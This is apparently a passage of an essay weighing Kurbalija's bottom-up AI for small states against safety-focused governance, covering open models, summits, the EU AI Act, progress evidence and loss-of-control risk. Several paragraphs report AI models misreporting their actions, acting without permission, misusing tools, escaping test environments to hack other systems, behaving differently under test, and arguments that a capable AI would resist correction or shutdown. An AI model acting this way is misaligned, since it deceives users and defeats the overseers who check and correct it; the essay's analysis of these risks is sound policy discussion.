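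Lower costs make bottom-up AI affordable, but they don't give anyone a financial reason to prefer it. The models that companies host are getting cheaper too, and a ministry with a few hundred questions a day may find it cheaper to rent one than to run a server and pay someone to maintain it.

The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed ones. The gap hardly matters for summarising a meeting, but it may matter in a negotiation if the other side uses a better model to look for weaknesses in a draft treaty. Kurbalija also predicted in January 2026 that agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, would not be the critical development of the year. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An organisation that plans only for summaries and standard letters could miss much of what AI can do.

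Bottom-up AI also depends on training that somebody else paid for. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) explains that many companies and researchers with limited resources have adapted open models because training their own would cost too much. At the December 2023 session, a participant named Parminder said that a small system inherits the biases of the model underneath it, and that big systems generally conquer small ones unless policy protects them. Kurbalija thought the obstacle was a lack of political will, and that companies such as Meta and IBM were already seeing the danger of centralised knowledge. This view relies heavily on companies' good sense. They could stop releasing open models for commercial reasons, or governments could restrict the models for fear of misuse. Users would keep the copies they had, but these would gradually fall behind newer models.

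### Advice to small states

In the webinar, Kurbalija said that if he were prime minister of Ruritania, a fictional small country, he would spend money on schools, on preserving local knowledge and on open-source platforms. When people at UN events complain that their country has no large language model, he answers, "who cares?" He said even Apple had slowed work on its own model. He thought a slow start could be a blessing for developing countries because they would avoid the rush into hardware, which he said took 80% of investment and brought only marginal improvements.

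Four days after the webinar, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini. The deal makes Apple an awkward example for Kurbalija. It supports his view that not everyone needs to build a model, but Apple is relying on one of the few companies whose power he fears.

Small states' advice to one another is closer to Kurbalija's on skills than on computing power and AI models. IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore's digital regulator compiled with Rwanda for a forum of 108 countries, begins with skills and cites Estonia, which trains 10% of its public employees each year. It also treats computing power as a key building block, and suggests dedicated data centres for national security and rented cloud services for less sensitive work. Some countries in the playbook are taking steps that Kurbalija would skip. Bhutan is developing a model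 for its national language, and Finland used only Finnish models in a trial on drafting laws.

The World Bank promotes a similar idea, "small AI", which its *Small AI, big impact* describes as affordable, accessible and specific to its context. Kenyan farmers photograph a diseased leaf, and an app called Nuru diagnoses it without a continuous internet connection. In Ghana, a maths tutor called Rori costs about $5 per pupil a year and, by the Bank's account, produces gains equal to an extra year of schooling. But pupils reach Rori through WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The Bank mainly wants tools that are cheap and useful, whereas Kurbalija also cares about who ends up with the knowledge.

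They disagree about timing as well. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) tells governments there is "no time to delay" investment in connectivity, computing power, local data and digital skills. Both can be partly right, because a country that waits a year to buy computing power will get more for its money. It may not get another chance to train teachers or record its oldest storytellers if it puts those off.

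Keeping knowledge at home puts small languages at a disadvantage. Global models handle a language badly if they were trained on little text in it, so some Baltic strategies include giving national collections of texts to global companies, while others involve building specialised tools, according to Instytut Europy Środkowej's *Small Languages, Big Models*. Kurbalija's distinction partly addresses this problem, since a ministry could share newspapers and dictionaries but keep its negotiators' notes private. The distinction is harder to apply to folk tales or medical traditions, which make good training text but are also the kind of knowledge he wants communities to control.

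### Who has a seat

Small states also have to live with rules that others write. The AI summits that began at Bletchley are typically by invitation. The AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of the industry, notes that the second day has consistently consisted of closed talks between governments and companies, with very few civil society groups present. The summits' focus has also shifted from safety to "action" and then to "impact". According to Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), almost everyone at the 2026 summit in India agreed that a few dominant companies must not control AI, but nobody could agree on what sovereignty meant.

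More countries can take part in discussions at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, and scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. This partly addresses the concern in the small states' playbook that debates on AI norms may overlook small states. But the panel summarises research and does not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue cannot make binding decisions.

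Kurbalija doubts that such meetings do much for citizens. He avoids the big AI events and judges them by whether they help governments keep the social contract, in which citizens pay taxes and serve in the army and the state protects them in return. The state often cannot protect them online, as the Serbian who lost his YouTube channel found. This is a fair test of a government, but a panel of scientists would struggle to meet it because scientists have no power over YouTube. The panel could still help a ministry with 40 diplomats, which cannot test a frontier model itself and would otherwise have to rely on the seller's claims.

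## Where he and safety-focused governance part

A ministry without the means to test a frontier model would also be unable to undo the damage if the model proved dangerous. Supporters of safety-focused governance want policy to address severe risks from the most capable models through testing, capability thresholds, incident reporting and limits on training or release. They think the tests and limits have to come first because some harms could be so large or so permanent that nobody could learn from the mistake.

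### The case for acting early

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI risks in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that governments set up after the Bletchley summit. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI's abilities change fast but evidence about the risks comes in slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but "waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies vulnerable to potential risks". One of those risks is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time could not cause this but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working on their own. They did not recommend any particular policy.

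*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises how people might lose control of AI. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, whose golden touch made his food inedible. A capable system would have reason to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. If it also learned to improve itself, its abilities might grow very quickly. Its makers might then notice the mistake in its goals only after the system could stop them from correcting it. Swoboda and colleagues add that if superintelligence poses this risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

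Every step in this story is open to dispute, especially how fast AI could improve itself. A government that doesn't accept all of it can still want capable models tested, because people could also misuse them. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". He rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. This position also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since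 the company sells AI.

One of two existing instruments is the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the review. The Commission can evaluate a model, order its maker to restrict or recall it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers research and testing inside a company, a dispute that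 Constantin (2026) described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which its supporters most want to intervene.

The other instrument is voluntary. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend, and the security of its trained parameters, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the announcement. A commenter there asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one training run and was due a break anyway, which outsiders cannot easily determine.

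The delay may also achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland expects a larger effect from the company's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. Continuing that practice might delay the full automation of such research by about two weeks.

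### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Kurbalija's comparison of superintelligence with a toy that distracts a crying baby is a short version of what Swoboda and colleagues call the "Distraction Argument". They reconstruct it in two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives come to dominate policy debates, where they argue for self-regulation;
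- companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives already dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported",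 though they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning its training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

Most of this is persuasive, but the California example is weaker than it looks. Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, but legislators had still spent time on it that they could have spent on something else. One of the seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

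The evidence on public opinion is better. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about different risks. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

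This is strong evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one AI risk at a time. But reading a few headlines is much less exposure than years of news coverage, so an effect that builds slowly could still exist. The experiments also measured concern, which people can add without giving anything up, whereas regulators have limited staff. An inspector who is testing a frontier model cannot investigate a biased hiring tool at the same time.

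Kurbalija's complaint is therefore stronger when it concerns officials' time and money. For example, the 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' review covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier. They explain that they wanted to complement other work, including the UN scientific panel's. That is a sensible division of labour if the panel has the people and money to do its share. Comparing regulators' budgets, staff and completed cases on everyday harms before and after Bletchley would do more to settle the question than another survey.

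### Is loss of control still an "unknown unknown"?

Kurbalija placed the idea of AI turning from servant into master in his most distant and least understood class of risks. Companies have since begun to measure some of the behaviour that could lead to this. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was more capable than its predecessors but did worse on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

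OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, and OpenAI did not know about one case for a week (Fortune, 2026).

None of this is loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because people found out and regained control, but none of it fits Kurbalija's label either. OpenAI knew what to look for, compared the model with its predecessor and cancelled a product because of the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk, alongside other kinds of testing. Researchers do not know how likely a catastrophe is, but they have a good idea of which questions to ask.

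The cancelled release could reassure a sceptic. Swoboda and colleagues use the name "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" for the argument that humans would have several opportunities to stop a dangerous machine, starting with the decision to build it. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at such a checkpoint. But the checkpoint worked because somebody had paid for the tests and was willing to act on them, as advocates of safety-focused governance want. Swoboda and colleagues are less hopeful about checkpoints after superintelligence, such as switching it off, because a system better than people at planning and persuasion might get around them.

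A recent lawsuit gives some support to Kurbalija's trust in ordinary law. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over 80 "loss-of-control incidents", as Linford (2026) reported in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*. If the state wins, existing law will have been applied to a danger that he had left for later, but only after the incidents happened, which is too late to prevent irreparable harm.

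Results from several generations of models would show who is closer to the truth. If deception and unauthorised actions become rarer as models become more capable, there will be a good case for ranking loss of control low. Such behaviour became more common with GPT-6.1 Astra. The results would have to come from everyday use as well as tests, because Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish between the two.

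### Has progress levelled off?

Timing depends partly on how fast AI improves. Kurbalija saw a plateau in January 2026. "You can add more NVIDIA cards, but you won't get better inference", he said of it, according to Digital Watch's transcript. NVIDIA is the leading maker of AI chips, and inference is when a trained model produces answers.

He was already mistaken about inference. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ended before his webinar, reported large gains from letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. They also found that more computing power in initial training still helped. Over the rest of 2026 the evidence against a plateau became much stronger:

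| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% of projects (October 2025) | 41.3% of projects (November 2026) |
| Speed at which OpenAI's pretraining loss fell | 2022 through 2025, the baseline | About seven times as fast since early 2026 |

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the first measure in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic published the November score, for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model fell short on nearly six projects in ten, and two other leading models scored about 21%. But the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

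The second measure, pretraining loss, shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. OpenAI published its record in November 2026, using its own computer code as the unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the research organisation METR calculated the change of pace. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

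Kurbalija predicted that the answers would stop getting better, and they have not, but he has a partial defence. If loss fell faster than the scaling laws suggest, better methods probably account for some of the gain, and he may be right that chips alone bring diminishing returns. The record also comes from only one company and one kind of text.

His forecast that agents would not be the critical development of 2026 has also held up poorly. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which works without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In a demonstration it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Companies choose their own demonstrations, so the freelance projects are better evidence. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) also reports that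 agents are doing valuable work in software and science, though Benaich invests in AI companies. Kurbalija also warned that connections between organisations' software and outside models give attackers a way in. That warning has held up better, since agents do much of their work through such connections.

Progress could still plateau. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that shortages of data or energy would slow it before 2030. If a plateau comes, scores on work like the freelance projects should stay flat for several generations of models, even as companies add chips. For now, Kurbalija cannot use a plateau as a reason to put off dealing with superintelligence.

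### Does spreading AI widely make it safer?

Bottom-up AI depends on open-weight models, which make it harder for one company to set the terms for everyone. Bengio and colleagues agree that these models bring significant benefits, particularly to people and organisations with fewer resources.

A developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. The European Commission may order a recall, but it cannot collect copies from thousands of private computers. Theft creates a similar problem for closed models, which is one reason Anthropic gave for delaying its training run.

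Biology is the most worrying case. BISI notes that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the best performers, are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. But these are specialised scientific programs, very different from a chatbot that searches fisheries reports, and the figures do not measure how many people could turn the tools' output into a weapon.

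Keeping models closed does not prevent misuse either. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. A ban on open models may hurt defenders in poor countries most, because they can least afford the alternatives.

The two sides could settle much of this by setting rules according to what a model can do. The AI Act already does this in part, exempting open-source models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Most bottom-up AI would fall below that threshold. The threshold will need regular revision, though, because in a few years a laptop may run a model as capable as today's best. Trials could help to set it by comparing what novices achieve with an open model and with ordinary reference works. The two sides would still disagree about how much extra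 danger to accept in exchange for depending less on a few companies.

### Where they agree

People who fear extinction from AI do not always trust the companies that warn of it. Lifland wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, despite the problems this would cause, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Kurbalija's fear of being ruled by the owners of AI leads to much the same conclusion. Both sides also have reason to watch how safety rules affect competition, since large companies can pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones.

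They also share some everyday worries. Bengio and colleagues' review covers risks to human autonomy and cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, which is Kurbalija's complaint about students and their essays.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also contributed to that review, offers a way to connect such harms with extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence escaping control, kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the "accumulative" route, many less severe disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

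The disruptions come from six familiar kinds of social risk: unaccountable systems and owners, bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political, economic or environmental stability. Kurbalija's fears fit easily into these categories. Suppose fake videos have destroyed trust in elections and most ministries can no longer work without two or three AI suppliers. A cyberattack on those suppliers, which a healthier society would survive, might then bring down governments that could neither communicate nor convince anyone they were telling the truth.

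Like AlgorithmWatch's argument about weakened democracies, the theory supports Kurbalija by making work on present harms part of preventing extinction. But it is hard to test, because Kasirzadeh does not work out where the critical threshold lies, and without one almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse. The theory also does not justify setting aside the decisive route, since Kasirzadeh treats the two routes as complementary and wants governments to address both. Incident reporting would help with either, because a regulator that collects reports of small failures is more likely to notice when they are adding up and when one of them is a warning of something much larger.
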